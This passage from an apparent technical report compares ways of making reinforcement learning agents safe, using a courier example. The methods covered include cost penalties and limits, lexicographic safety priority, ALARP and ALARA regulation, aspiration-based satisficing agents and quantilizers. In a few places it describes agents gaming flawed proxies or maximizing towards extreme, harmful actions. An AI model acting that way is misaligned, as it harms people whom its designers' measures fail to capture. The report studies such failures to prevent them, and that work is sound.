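The penalty per unit of harm is hard to set correctly because the range that works depends on the rewards. In this example, the range from 0.5 to 2 leaves the designer plenty of room for error. But if parcels become twice as valuable, careful driving earns 20 and fast driving 60, and the range becomes 1 to 4. A penalty of 0.8, which used to keep the courier careful, now gives careful driving a score of 16 and fast driving a score of 24, so the courier switches to fast driving and causes 45 units of harm.

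An obvious precaution is to combine the penalty with the limit and maximize J_r − λJ_c subject to J_c ≤ d. With the doubled rewards and λ = 0.8, the limit then keeps the courier at the equal mix, for a reward of 40 and a cost of 25. The limit protects against setting λ too low, but if λ is too high, the courier stands still whatever the limit is.

### Strict priority for safety

Some designers would rather not specify how much task reward a given gain in safety is worth. The lexicographic method of Skalse and colleagues requires only an order of importance, such as safety first and the task second. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In the simplest version, the agent keeps two running estimates for every action, one of the safety and one of the task reward it can expect from then on. It chooses an action in four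 steps.

1. It finds the action with the highest safety estimate.
2. It keeps every action whose safety estimate is within a small tolerance τ of that one and discards the rest.
3. Among the actions it has kept, it finds the highest task estimate and again keeps everything within τ.
4. It picks at random from what is left.

During training, the agent also explores by occasionally trying arbitrary actions, and it does this less often over time. When it updates its task estimates, it assumes that its later actions will also come from the safe set, so a large reward that it could reach only through a later unsafe action doesn't raise its estimate of the current action.

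The tolerance lets task performance affect the agent's choice between options with nearly equal safety estimates. Suppose two corridors are equally safe, each with a true safety value of −3, and one is much faster. Estimates learned from experience are never exact, so the agent may have −3.02 for the fast corridor and −2.99 for the slow one. With no tolerance, it would take the slow corridor because of this small estimation error. With τ = 0.1, it treats the two as equally safe and takes the fast one.

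Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to a policy that is best in this strict order. Their conditions include finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The tolerance must also be above zero but smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of two actions. (This must mean actions whose values differ, since the task affects the choice only between actions that tie on safety.) They admit that the condition on the tolerance is strong, because in general nobody can work out the gap beforehand.

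They therefore add a guarantee that, for any tolerance τ, the agent's total long-run safety falls short of the best possible by at most τ/(1 − γ), where each step counts γ times as much as the one before. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, the shortfall can reach 10 units, twice the cost of careful driving over a run, even though the tolerance looks negligible at a single step.

The tolerance also determines whether strict priority is usable. With no tolerance, the courier never moves. If it may exceed the lowest possible cost by 0.1 over a whole run, it can drive carefully in 2 percent of its runs, for a reward of 0.2. A tolerance of 5 lets it drive carefully all the time, and a tolerance of 25 leads to the equal mix, the same solution as under the hard limit. A generous tolerance therefore makes strict priority work like a hard limit, and the designer still has to choose a number. But the tolerance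 is measured from the lowest achievable cost. If the safest policy had a cost of 30, a hard limit of 25 would be impossible to meet, while the lexicographic courier would still look for a policy with a cost close to 30. Skalse and colleagues recommend their approach when a designer wants as much safety as possible but doesn't know how much is attainable.

A second version of the method adjusts the policy directly. It first improves safety as far as it can, records the level it reached, and then raises reward while keeping safety within a shrinking tolerance of that level. It enforces this constraint with the same kind of multiplier as ordinary constrained methods. In practice the two stages run at the same time, and the policy learns the task more slowly than it learns safety.

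Skalse and colleagues tested three lexicographic agents against three constrained methods, running each ten times in every environment. In the first environment, the agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost if the cart leaves a safe region. All three lexicographic agents learned fairly safe behaviour. One earned about as much reward as agents trained without regard to safety, while the other two cut cost further and earned less reward.

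The second environment is a large grid with a goal, some unsafe squares and a 10 percent chance at each step of being pushed in a random direction. The agent that had done best with the cart was the safest here but earned no reward. The other two lexicographic agents were about as safe as the better of the constrained methods and earned the most reward, so giving safety strict priority doesn't always lead to inaction.

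In the third environment, a car has to cross a busy intersection. It gets 10 points for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each collision. None of the agents learned to avoid collisions better than an agent acting at random, but they did learn to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since an agent that can't improve on its first objective moves on to the second. That seems the wrong way for a real car to fail. An engineer would want a vehicle that can't avoid collisions to stop, or at least to report that it has found no safe policy, but a lexicographic agent has no level of harm at which it would do either.

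### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law sets a limit on risk and also requires employers to keep reducing risks below that limit until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the test to a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may leave it in place only by proving that the sacrifice would be grossly out of proportion to the risk.

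This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which rejects a safety measure as soon as its cost exceeds its benefit. Under ALARP, an employer must adopt a measure unless

cost of the measure > F × benefit of the measure,

where F, the disproportion factor, is at least 1. HSE has no formula for F and says that people must judge it case by case. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb that go back to a public inquiry of 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

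UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's position, works through an example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. It has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The checklist values preventing a death at £1.25 million, a serious injury at £140,000 and a slight injury at £11,000.

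| Harm prevented | Calculation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 × £1,250,000 × 0.00001 × 25 | £6,250 |
| Serious injuries | 40 × £140,000 × 0.00001 × 25 | £1,400 |
| Slight injuries | 200 × £11,000 × 0.00001 × 25 | £550 |
| Total | | £8,200 |

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company would spend no more than £8,200 to eliminate the risk. The checklist multiplies this limit by 10, to about £82,000, because the accident would be so severe. Both figures are in 2003 prices. UKOPA's 2026 guide puts the value of preventing a death at about £2.5 million or more, which would double the figure in the first row and bring reasonable spending on preventing deaths alone to £125,000.

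The same test applies to the courier. Suppose its designer values one unit of avoided harm at 0.3 units of reward. Slowing down from the equal mix to careful driving gives up 10 units of reward and avoids 20 units of harm, worth 6 units of reward. The sacrifice is about 1.7 times the benefit, so the courier could stay at the limit under ordinary cost-benefit analysis but would have to slow down under ALARP with a factor of 3. Standing still would give up another 10 units of reward to avoid 5 units of harm, worth 1.5. That sacrifice is about 6.7 times the benefit, which exceeds the factor of 3, so the courier may keep driving.

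In effect, ALARP is a limit combined with a penalty, and the penalty weight is F times the designer's valuation of harm. Here it is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which is within the range that keeps the courier careful. A factor of 10 at every level of risk would raise the weight to 3 and stop the courier altogether. HSE avoids this by allowing less disproportion where the risk is lower, so the pressure to improve safety weakens as an activity becomes safer but doesn't end at any threshold. Even below 1 in a million a year, the level of risk that HSE regards as broadly acceptable, UKOPA expects operators in its guide to take further measures if they are reasonably practicable.

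Two features of the British system have no obvious counterpart in a training objective with a single fixed λ. HSE settles most cases without any calculation, by comparing an employer's precautions with recognized good practice, and employers can't use a favourable calculation to avoid following that practice. The rules also favour safety when the estimates are uncertain. According to the 2004 checklist, estimates may be off by a factor of three or more, and a measure that fails the test by less than that margin isn't clearly unreasonable.

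### Radiation doses below the limit

The counterpart in radiation protection is "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. ICRP applies it to the size of each person's dose, the number of people exposed and the likelihood of exposure, "taking into account economic and societal factors". The aim is the largest margin of benefit over harm. ICRP relies mainly on this optimization for protection, and uses restrictions on individual doses to keep it from treating a few people very unfairly. This is nearly the reverse of a CMDP, in which the limit is the whole safety requirement.

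The United States may soon provide a test of what happens without the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to keep its dose limits but remove ALARA from its regulations, arguing that the linear no-threshold model may lead to excessive caution at low doses. It was still preparing the change at the end of August, according to Brumfiel (2026), *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. A "graded approach", with more duties at higher doses, would replace ALARA. For example, the American Institute of Physics notes that employers must train workers who may receive more than 100 millirem a year, one-fiftieth of the limit.

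The courier example raised the question of what happens to leftover slack, and the same question applies to people here, since doses might then rise to the limit. McDermott reports that the NRC expects doses to stay far below it because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive anyway, and the industry's trade association agrees. In this report's terms, they are saying that the constraint doesn't bind, because the policy that is best for business already has a low dose. This may be true of existing plants, but it is a prediction about incentives and would fail wherever a higher dose saves money.

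Kathryn Higley, who heads the US council on radiation protection, told McDermott that if ALARA goes, the country may need to bring its dose limit into line with the international one. The US limit of 5,000 millirem is generous, but this has hardly mattered because ALARA has kept the average worker's dose well below it. Similarly, a designer who sets an AI agent's cost limit at 25, expecting something else to keep cost near 5, has chosen the wrong limit if the agent has no incentive to go below it.

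Higley also gave an example against ALARA, in which reducing one harm can increase another that nobody is measuring. A worker who enters an area with airborne radioactive material may wear full protective clothing and a respirator to keep the dose down. The equipment slows the worker and can cause heat stress, which may do more damage than the radiation would have.

### Where the reductions stop

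Critics object that a duty to keep improving has no end. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, complained to McDermott that ALARA gave the industry a "moving target". In Britain, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported that people interpret "reasonably practicable" in ways that encourage risk aversion and add to costs and delays.

On paper, both regimes stop requiring reductions when the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth, or when economic and social factors outweigh it. UKOPA's guide explains that without a stopping point, people could spend boundless time and money trying to reduce a risk to zero, and economic activity would cease. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who wants to improve ALARA rather than abolish it, told McDermott that its opponents mistake it for a demand to minimize doses at any cost.

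HSE answers the objection in more detail in a list of fallacies about ALARP. It tells its inspectors that they can't insist on every possible precaution, and that a standard doesn't become compulsory because a few employers have adopted it. Older plants don't always have to match the newest equipment, and an employer may relax a precaution if new evidence shows that the hazard is smaller than people thought. Only stopping an activity removes its risk entirely, so HSE also accepts that some accidents will happen under ALARP, a concession that strict priority for safety rules out.

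These replies show that the rule has a stopping point, but not that people can find it. Whether they can depends largely on who decides what is reasonable. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the taskforce's final report recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government has accepted all of the taskforce's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. An AI designer faces the same decision. Nobody can train an agent on the word "reasonable", so someone has to choose a value for λ. That makes the stopping point exact, but it is only as well justified as the value chosen.

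### What the European rules on AI require

The European Union's AI Act requires risk to be both acceptable and reduced where possible. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks so that they can judge the residual risk (what remains after precautions) acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. The same paragraph requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks they have identified as far as is "technically feasible" through design and development, and to control those they can't eliminate. The article gives no number for acceptable risk and doesn't mention a safety margin.

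"Technically feasible" sounds more demanding than "reasonably practicable" because it leaves out cost. Other parts of Article 9 soften the duty by limiting it to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and by calling for an appropriate balance among the measures. The article has no test of gross disproportion, so it leaves open how much money or performance a provider must give up for a small gain in safety.

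The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, is closer to a threshold. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories must set criteria for accepting each systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm), with a safety margin for errors in their assessments, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. They may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. Once a model meets the criteria with the margin included, these acceptance rules don't require its developer to reduce the risk further. Under a literal reading of Article 9, by contrast, the provider of a high-risk system could still have to make one more feasible improvement.

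## The view that the agent should stop maximizing the task as well

Whether or not an agent keeps reducing harm below the limit, it usually still tries to earn as much reward as it can. Some researchers would instead set a target for the task alongside the limit on harm, so that once the agent reached the target, it would have no reason to go faster.

### Why give the task a target

Under a hard limit, the courier's cost rises from 5 to 25 only because faster driving earns more reward. Suppose the designer instead asks for an expected reward of exactly 15. If the courier mixes careful and fast driving, with a share p of its runs driven fast, it needs 10 + 20p = 15, so it drives fast in a quarter of its runs. Its cost is 15, and it leaves the other 10 units of slack unused because it gains nothing by using them.

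| Target | Share of fast runs | Cost | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 15 | 1/4 | 15 | 10 |
| 20 | 1/2 | 25 | 0 |
| 25 | 3/4 | 35 | −10 |

The effect depends on how high the target is. With a target of 20, the courier ends up exactly at the limit, as if it were still maximizing, and with a target of 25 it can't meet both the target and the limit.

A modest target also lets better safety equipment reduce the cost. Under the hard limit, the courier used the whole benefit of a soft bumper to drive fast more often. With a target of 15, it keeps the same mix of speeds, and the bumper cuts its cost from 15 to 12.

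Many tasks have a natural level of "enough". In *Aspiration-Based Designs 2* (2024), Jobst Heitzig and colleagues describe a household robot that shops for apples. The household eats 21 a week and likes to keep about five in reserve, so a robot that bought as many as possible would buy too many. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, make the same point about mowing the lawn or getting to work, which people can do well in many ways, none of which stands out as best.

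A second argument comes from *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which warns that an agent maximizing a flawed measure of success often takes extreme or nonsensical actions. A cost limit rules out only the harms that somebody thought to measure. Giving the agent a target to reach on the task, instead of having it maximize, also weakens the pressure towards unmeasured harms, although it doesn't rule them out.

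The main drawback of a fixed target is that it makes the agent act less safely when the task gets harder. Suppose roadworks cut the reward for careful driving from 10 to 5. To average 15, the courier now has to drive fast in 40 percent of its runs, and its cost rises from 15 to 21. The reverse happens when the task gets easier. If parcels double in value, careful driving earns 20, so the courier can drive carefully in three quarters of its runs and stand still in the rest, at a cost of 3.75. Under a fixed penalty, the same change could make it drive fast all the time. The rise in cost when conditions are bad is a good reason to keep the cost limit as well as the target.

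### Three meanings of satisficing

People use "satisficing" for at least three designs, with quite different results for the courier. One is Simon's rule of taking the first option that is good enough, which makes the courier's cost depend on the order in which it examines its policies.

In another sense, a satisficer is an agent that accepts any policy whose expected utility reaches a certain level. (Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome; for the courier, it is reward.) This definition leaves open which of the acceptable policies the agent picks. With a level of 15 and no cost limit, the courier could drive fast in every run and still be a satisficer. Heitzig and colleagues note that this kind of satisficer would also accept a policy that maximizes expected utility.

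The word can also refer to an agent that maximizes a bounded utility function, one that stops rising at some point. Suppose each careful run earns exactly 10 and each fast run exactly 30, and the designer caps the utility of a run at 15. A fast run is then worth 15 and a careful one 10. With the cost limit of 25, the courier still does best by mixing the two equally, so its cost is 25, as it was without the cap. The cap removes any reason to prefer 30 to 15, but this courier can only get above 10 in a single run by driving fast. An agent with a bounded utility function may also go to great lengths to remove the last small chance of missing the cap.

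Critics argue that agents that aim only for "good enough" may still turn into maximizers or seek power. Heitzig and colleagues try to avoid part of this problem with an "aspiration-based" agent, which has to make its expected total exactly equal to the target, so overshooting is as much a failure as falling short.

### How an aspiration-based agent meets its target

In the simplest version, the agent plans with a model of its surroundings that gives the probability of each result of each action. The total can be any quantity that adds up over an episode, such as apples bought, and more of it isn't necessarily better.

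Before acting, the agent works backwards from the end of the episode. For each state s, it computes the lowest and highest totals it could still expect to collect, V_min(s) and V_max(s). It also computes Q_min(s, a) and Q_max(s, a), the same two bounds if it takes action a first. It can meet a target exactly if the target lies between V_min and V_max in the starting state.

There is a crude way to do this. Let u be the position of the target A within the range,

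u = (A − V_min) / (V_max − V_min).

The agent could maximize for the whole episode with probability u and minimize for the whole episode otherwise. The courier's reward ranges from 0 to 30, so a target of 15 gives u = 1/2. The courier would drive fast half the time and stand still half the time. This gives the right average reward but a cost of 22.5 instead of 15. Heitzig and colleagues give a more alarming example, in which an agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature could randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

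Their algorithm tries to stay between the extremes by passing the target along from state to state.

1. For each action, the agent compares the current target with the range that the action allows. If the target lies outside the range, the agent moves it to the nearest end. The result is the target for that action, A(s, a).
2. It picks two actions, one with a target at or below the current one and one with a target at or above it.
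3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average of their two targets equal to the current target.
4. It carries out the chosen action and observes the new state, s′.
5. It sets u to the position of A(s, a) between Q_min(s, a) and Q_max(s, a). The new target has the same position in the range of the new state: A(s′) = V_min(s′) + u(V_max(s′) − V_min(s′)).

In a small version of the apple example, the robot can walk to the market, take public transport, or stay at home. Public transport gets it there in time with probability 2/3. At the market, it buys one or two packs of three apples. Walking therefore gives between 3 and 6 apples, public transport between 2 and 4 on average, and staying at home none.

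Suppose the target is 2.5 apples. If the robot picks staying at home and walking as its two actions, it raises the target for walking to 3. It then walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack, for an average of 2.5. If it picks public transport instead, 2.5 is already a quarter of the way through the range from 2 to 4. If it reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75, so it buys the second pack a quarter of the time. The average is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

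The method works because the rescaling in the last step is linear. Let δ be the amount the agent collects in the current step. If it meets every later target, its expected total after action a is

Σ P(s′ | s, a) [δ + V_min(s′) + u(V_max(s′) − V_min(s′))] = Q_min(s, a) + u(Q_max(s, a) − Q_min(s, a)) = A(s, a).

Good luck in one branch thus offsets bad luck in another. Heitzig and colleagues prove by backward induction that the agent meets any achievable target exactly if its model of the world is correct.

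The method still involves some maximizing. When the agent moves a target to the top of an action's range and then takes that action, it has to maximize for the rest of the episode. Heitzig and colleagues suggest replacing the two extreme policies with more moderate ones. If the courier's reference policies are careful driving, with a cost of 10, and fast driving, with a cost of 30, a target of 15 gives a mix a quarter of the way from careful to fast. The choice of reference policies can therefore matter as much for safety as the target does.

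Another remedy is to rescale the target to each action's range in the first step as well, but this makes the outcome more erratic. Consider an agent that can buy at most one apple a day for two days and has a target of one apple. It would toss a coin each day to decide whether to buy. Half the time it would end up with either no apples or two, even though it could have bought exactly one.

### Targets for several quantities

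A single target can't capture both "deliver enough parcels" and "don't hit anything". Dima, Heitzig and colleagues extend the method to several quantities. The designer specifies a set of acceptable averages, and this set must be convex, meaning that any mix of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. One of their examples is buying ten apples or oranges in total for at most a euro each. The courier's target set could be a reward between 14 and 16 and a cost of at most 20, which makes the cost limit one edge of the set.

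For two quantities, the agent needs three reference policies whose expected totals are the corners of a triangle that overlaps with the target set. The courier already has three such policies in standing still, careful driving and fast driving, and every mix of them gives a point in the triangle. With d quantities, the agent needs d + 1 reference policies.

In each state, the agent picks one candidate action freely from all available actions, and another in the direction of each corner. For each candidate, it shifts the target set, and shrinks it if necessary, until it fits within what that action can achieve. It then assigns the candidates probabilities that keep the average inside the original target set and make the freely chosen action as likely as possible. After acting, it fits the target set to the new state in the same way.

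Dima and colleagues point out that the targets can also be probabilities. A designer could ask for at least a 95 percent chance of delivering a parcel and at most a 1 percent chance of a collision, if some policy achieves both. They also show that their agent avoids maximizing in some situations where an ordinary satisficer with one quantity and a minimum level could still maximize. Their agent starts with no upper limit on its total, but as the target range shrinks, the upper end may fall below the highest achievable total.

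Their numerical tests measured computing effort. In randomly generated environments, the number of planning rounds needed to find suitable reference policies grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. This suggests the method is practical for small models, but doesn't show that the resulting agents cause less harm.

### Choosing among the policies that meet the target

Usually only one or a few policies earn the most reward, but many may hit a target. If the courier drives carefully in a share c of its runs and divides the rest between fast driving and standing still to average a reward of 15, its cost is 22.5 − 10c. The share c can range from 0 to 3/4, so the cost can range from 22.5 down to 15. All these mixes meet both the target and the limit, so the designer can choose a safer one. At a target of 20, only the equal mix of careful and fast driving meets the limit.

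The simplest criterion is the cost itself, but aspiration-based agents can also use criteria that don't depend on knowing what counts as harm. Dima and colleagues propose one that they call disordering potential. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it malfunctioned or set out to do so. The agent computes it backwards from the end of the episode:

H(s) = log Σ exp(H(s, a)),

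where the sum runs over the available actions, and H(s, a) is the unpredictability that follows from action a. If each action leads with certainty to the end of the episode, every H(s, a) is zero and H(s) is just the logarithm of the number of actions. It is about 0.7 with two actions and 2.1 with eight. An agent that keeps this number low avoids putting itself in a position to cause chaos, even if it has no plans to. Another of their criteria is how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do the same job.

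Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any such criterion outright, because that would bring back the kind of optimization they want to avoid. They suggest choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(−βg), where g is the action's combined score on the criteria and lower is safer. The parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours low scores. Suppose the courier applied this rule to whole policies, with cost as the score, and chose between the mixes with costs of 15 and 22.5. At β = 0.1, it would pick the safer mix about 68 percent of the time, for an average cost of about 17.4. At β = 1, it would almost always pick the safer mix.

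When the criterion is right, choosing at random among adequate actions tends to give a worse result than choosing the best one. That loss is worth accepting if the criterion may be wrong, because a random choice is unlikely to land on an especially harmful action. This reasoning, which is similar to the idea behind quantilizers, holds only if harmful ways of meeting the target are rare, and for some tasks they may be common.

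Heitzig's group has also found that plausible criteria can produce the extreme behaviour they are meant to prevent. In one of its toy examples, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can collect at most six a day. A penalty on targets near the ends of the achievable range made the agent collect six apples on each of the first two days. A penalty on extreme daily amounts made it collect nothing for four days, so it had to collect six on each of the last two. Both penalties were based only on the next step. Disordering potential takes the whole future into account, but computing it requires a good model of that future.

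### Learning to hit a target

Most reinforcement learning agents start without a model of their environment and learn from experience. Heitzig's group first tried to build aspiration-based agents this way in 2023, using variants of Q-learning and of its neural-network version, DQN. The group tested them on three tasks: a repeated choice among options with noisy payoffs, a boat race on a small grid, and an empty grid with an exit. It scaled the rewards so that a maximizing agent would earn 1.

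The first variant had a fixed setting between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent aimed for that fraction of the way from the lowest to the highest estimated value. Total reward rose in proportion to the setting in the repeated choice, as expected, but the relationship looked quadratic in the boat race. This can happen when the setting affects both whether the agent reaches a valuable state and what it does there. The two effects multiply, so a setting of one half may yield a quarter of the maximum. A designer therefore can't tell from the setting how much reward the agent will get.

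The group then specified the total directly and had the agent rescale its target from one step to the next, much as in the planning algorithm. Training was often unstable. The estimates were too low at first, so the target looked hard to reach and the agent chose maximizing actions. It overshot the target, and later in training it learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of each episode.

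Simply subtracting each reward from the target gave more stable results, although it can miss the target even with perfect knowledge. Suppose an agent with a target of 10 has an even chance of collecting 15 or 1 on its first step. After a 15, it would need −5, and if it can't lose reward, it ends with 15. After a 1, it can collect 9 more and end with 10, so its average is 12.5 instead of 10.

Learning the upper and lower bounds separately helped. After a million training steps, rescaling matched subtraction in the repeated choice and the boat race, but the agents still did poorly on the empty grid. Aiming for a target is harder than maximizing because the agent has to know how much each action is worth, not just which is best. Errors in these estimates can also be dangerous, since an agent that underestimates its options behaves like a maximizer.

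The group then switched to planning with a known model. Dima and colleagues later reported that preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest learning is viable after all. The 2023 experiments measured how closely agents hit their targets and did not test whether hitting them made the agents safer.

### Learning when to stop looking

Mathematicians have stronger results for a simpler problem, in which an agent only has to find an option that is good enough. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. The agent tries them one at a time and learns from the results. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm.

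*Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2023) measures loss against a satisfaction level S instead. Each time the agent chooses an arm with average reward μ, it adds max(S − μ, 0) to its satisficing regret, so exceeding S brings no benefit. The paper's simplest algorithm tries each arm once. After that, it plays the arm with the highest average reward so far if that average is at least S, and otherwise picks an arm at random.

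If the best arm has an average μ* above S, the expected satisficing regret never exceeds

Σ (Δ + 2/Δ + 2Δ/(μ* − S)²),

where the sum runs over the arms below S and Δ is how far each falls short. Suppose the courier is choosing between two routes with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, and S is 0.7. The bound is then 0.2 + 10 + 10 = 20.2, however long the courier works. Since each trip on the worse route falls short by 0.2, the courier takes that route about 101 times at most on average. A standard learner such as UCB1, which favours arms that might still turn out to be good, never completely stops testing the worse ones, and its regret keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of trials.

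In one experiment, Michel and colleagues used 20 arms with averages from 0 to 0.95 and set S at 0.8, which four arms reached. Sat-UCB, a more elaborate version of their algorithm, soon settled on a satisfactory arm, while UCB1 kept exploring. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) introduces another algorithm, SELECT. With a finite set of arms and a reachable threshold of 0.7, SELECT's satisficing regret barely increased after 2,500 steps. The paper also tests SELECT where the options form a continuum, as driving speeds do.

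Ending exploration early can make an agent safer if trying unfamiliar options is dangerous. However, these agents still choose the most rewarding option they have tried. Michel and colleagues' simplest algorithm plays the arm with the highest observed average reward, so a courier that had earned the most by driving fast would keep driving fast.

The same is true of Hajiabolhassan and Ortner's algorithm, which extends the result to Markov decision processes, where actions also change the agent's situation. The algorithm computes the best policy for its current estimate of the environment, follows that policy if the estimated reward is high enough, and otherwise explores further. The proof that regret stays bounded also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can always recover from a mistake, but the accidents that matter most for safety are often irreversible.

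### When the target is out of reach

An overambitious target turns an aspiration-based agent into a maximizer if the agent moves its target to the nearest achievable value. If the designer asked the courier for 40, which no policy can deliver, such an agent would aim for 30, drive fast in every run and incur a cost of 45.

Sat-UCB is designed to fall back on UCB1 when no arm reaches S, and Michel and colleagues prove that its ordinary regret then grows only logarithmically. In their experiments, it usually did slightly worse than UCB1 because it first explored at random. SELECT had lower ordinary regret than Sat-UCB when the level was set at 1.5, which no arm could reach.

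Shinriki and colleagues study an agent that scores each arm by multiplying the arm's share of past trials by the difference between its average reward and the target, then picks the arm with the highest score. If any arms average above the target, the agent sticks to those. If none does, every score is negative, and a smaller share of trials brings an arm's score closer to zero, which favors arms the agent has rarely tried.

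Suppose the target is 1.0, and the agent has spent 90 percent of its trials on an arm that averages 0.9 and 10 percent on one that averages 0.3. Their scores are −0.09 and −0.07, so the agent tries the worse arm again. In the long run, the two scores become equal when the better arm gets seven eighths of the trials and the worse arm gets one eighth. The agent therefore keeps trying an arm it has good reason to think is worse, and loses an average of 0.075 per trial compared with always choosing the better one.

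Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight arms, each giving a reward of 1 or 0 with its own randomly drawn probability. With a fixed target of 1.0, regret grew linearly. They then let the agent lower its target as evidence against the other arms accumulated, and regret fell below that of an improved version of Sat-UCB. In the two-arm example, after three successes in ten trials of the worse arm, the rule would lower the target from 1.0 to about 0.90002. They have tested the rule only with rewards of 1 or 0 and arms whose average rewards don't change, and they have not proved that it is optimal.

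For an agent in the real world, endless experimenting could be worse than maximizing, because the agent keeps trying actions that have already turned out badly. Lowering the target stops this, but the new target is just above the best average the agent has seen, so the agent ends up choosing the option that looks best. To get a courier that settles for less, a designer would have to know roughly how much the courier can achieve and set the target well below that.

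## The view that selection among actions should be limited

A designer who doesn't know enough to set a good target can instead limit how selective the agent is. The agent starts from actions that people already trust, such as those a human would take in its place, and favours the better ones only to a limited extent. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed such an agent in 2015 and called it a quantilizer. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

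### How a quantilizer chooses

The designer supplies a base distribution D that gives each action's probability under trusted behaviour, a proxy U that scores the actions, and a fraction q. The agent then chooses an action in three steps.

1. It ranks all the actions by U, best first.
2. It goes down the list, adding up the actions' probabilities under D, until the total reaches q.
3. It picks one of these actions at random, giving each a probability of D(a)/q.

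If the last action takes the total probability above q, the agent counts only enough of that action's probability to reach q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what the base would do. With q = 1, it imitates the base. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that considers only actions the base might take.

A quantilizer uses rewards only to rank policies, so it has no fixed level of reward to reach. If roadworks halve the reward for careful driving, the courier's policies stay in the same order and its behaviour doesn't change. A courier with a fixed target would then drive fast more often.

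### The bound on hidden harm

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. By construction, Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any harm that the proxy leaves out, with c(a) at least zero for every action. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times what the base would cause. The designer only has to believe that the base causes little enough harm for this bound to be tolerable, and nobody has to know what the harm is.

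Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, and one of them causes a harm of 1,000 and also has the highest proxy score.

| Agent | Chance of the harmful action | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.001 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 1,000 |

This is the worst case, and each quantilizer's harm is exactly 1/q times the base's. If the harmful action ranked in the lower nine tenths, neither quantilizer would take it.

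Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected proxy score. Suppose a designer requires that, for every possible non-negative harm, the agent's expected harm be at most 1/q times the base's. This must hold even for a harm that only one action causes, so the agent can't give any action more than 1/q times its probability under the base. The expected score is highest when the agent gives the highest-scoring action this maximum probability, then the second highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

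The theorem assumes that the designer knows nothing about the harm except that the base rarely causes it. A designer who knows, for example, that speed causes the harm can do better by penalizing speed. The theorem also gives no bound on the harm if the agent takes an action that the base never takes. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) points out that this problem affects many methods that mix imitation with optimization. These methods pick the action with the best weighted sum of the two, and when actions are continuous, any single action has zero probability under the base.

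### Hidden benefits

The bound covers hidden harms, but an action can also have good effects that the proxy leaves out. Carey writes true performance as U + I, where I is the hidden part, and assumes that the average of I under the base is at least −k. If I is never above some ceiling c, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least

E[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q,

where E[U] is its expected proxy score. With c = 0 this is Taylor's bound.

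Without a ceiling on hidden benefits, a quantilizer's losses have no limit. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 equally likely actions bring a hidden benefit of 1, and the other 100 cause a hidden harm of 9. The base breaks even, so k is 0. But if the harmful actions have the highest proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks only from those and loses 9 every time, which is the largest loss the formula allows. If each hidden benefit were 1,000, each harm could be 9,000 and the base would still break even, but the quantilizer would lose 9,000 every time.

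Carey proves that only pure imitation has a guarantee in that case. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the base does and another less often. If the first action has an enormous hidden harm and the second an enormous hidden benefit, the two can cancel out under the base but not under the new strategy. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits aren't, either pure imitation or pure maximizing has the best guarantee, and quantilizers in between do worse.

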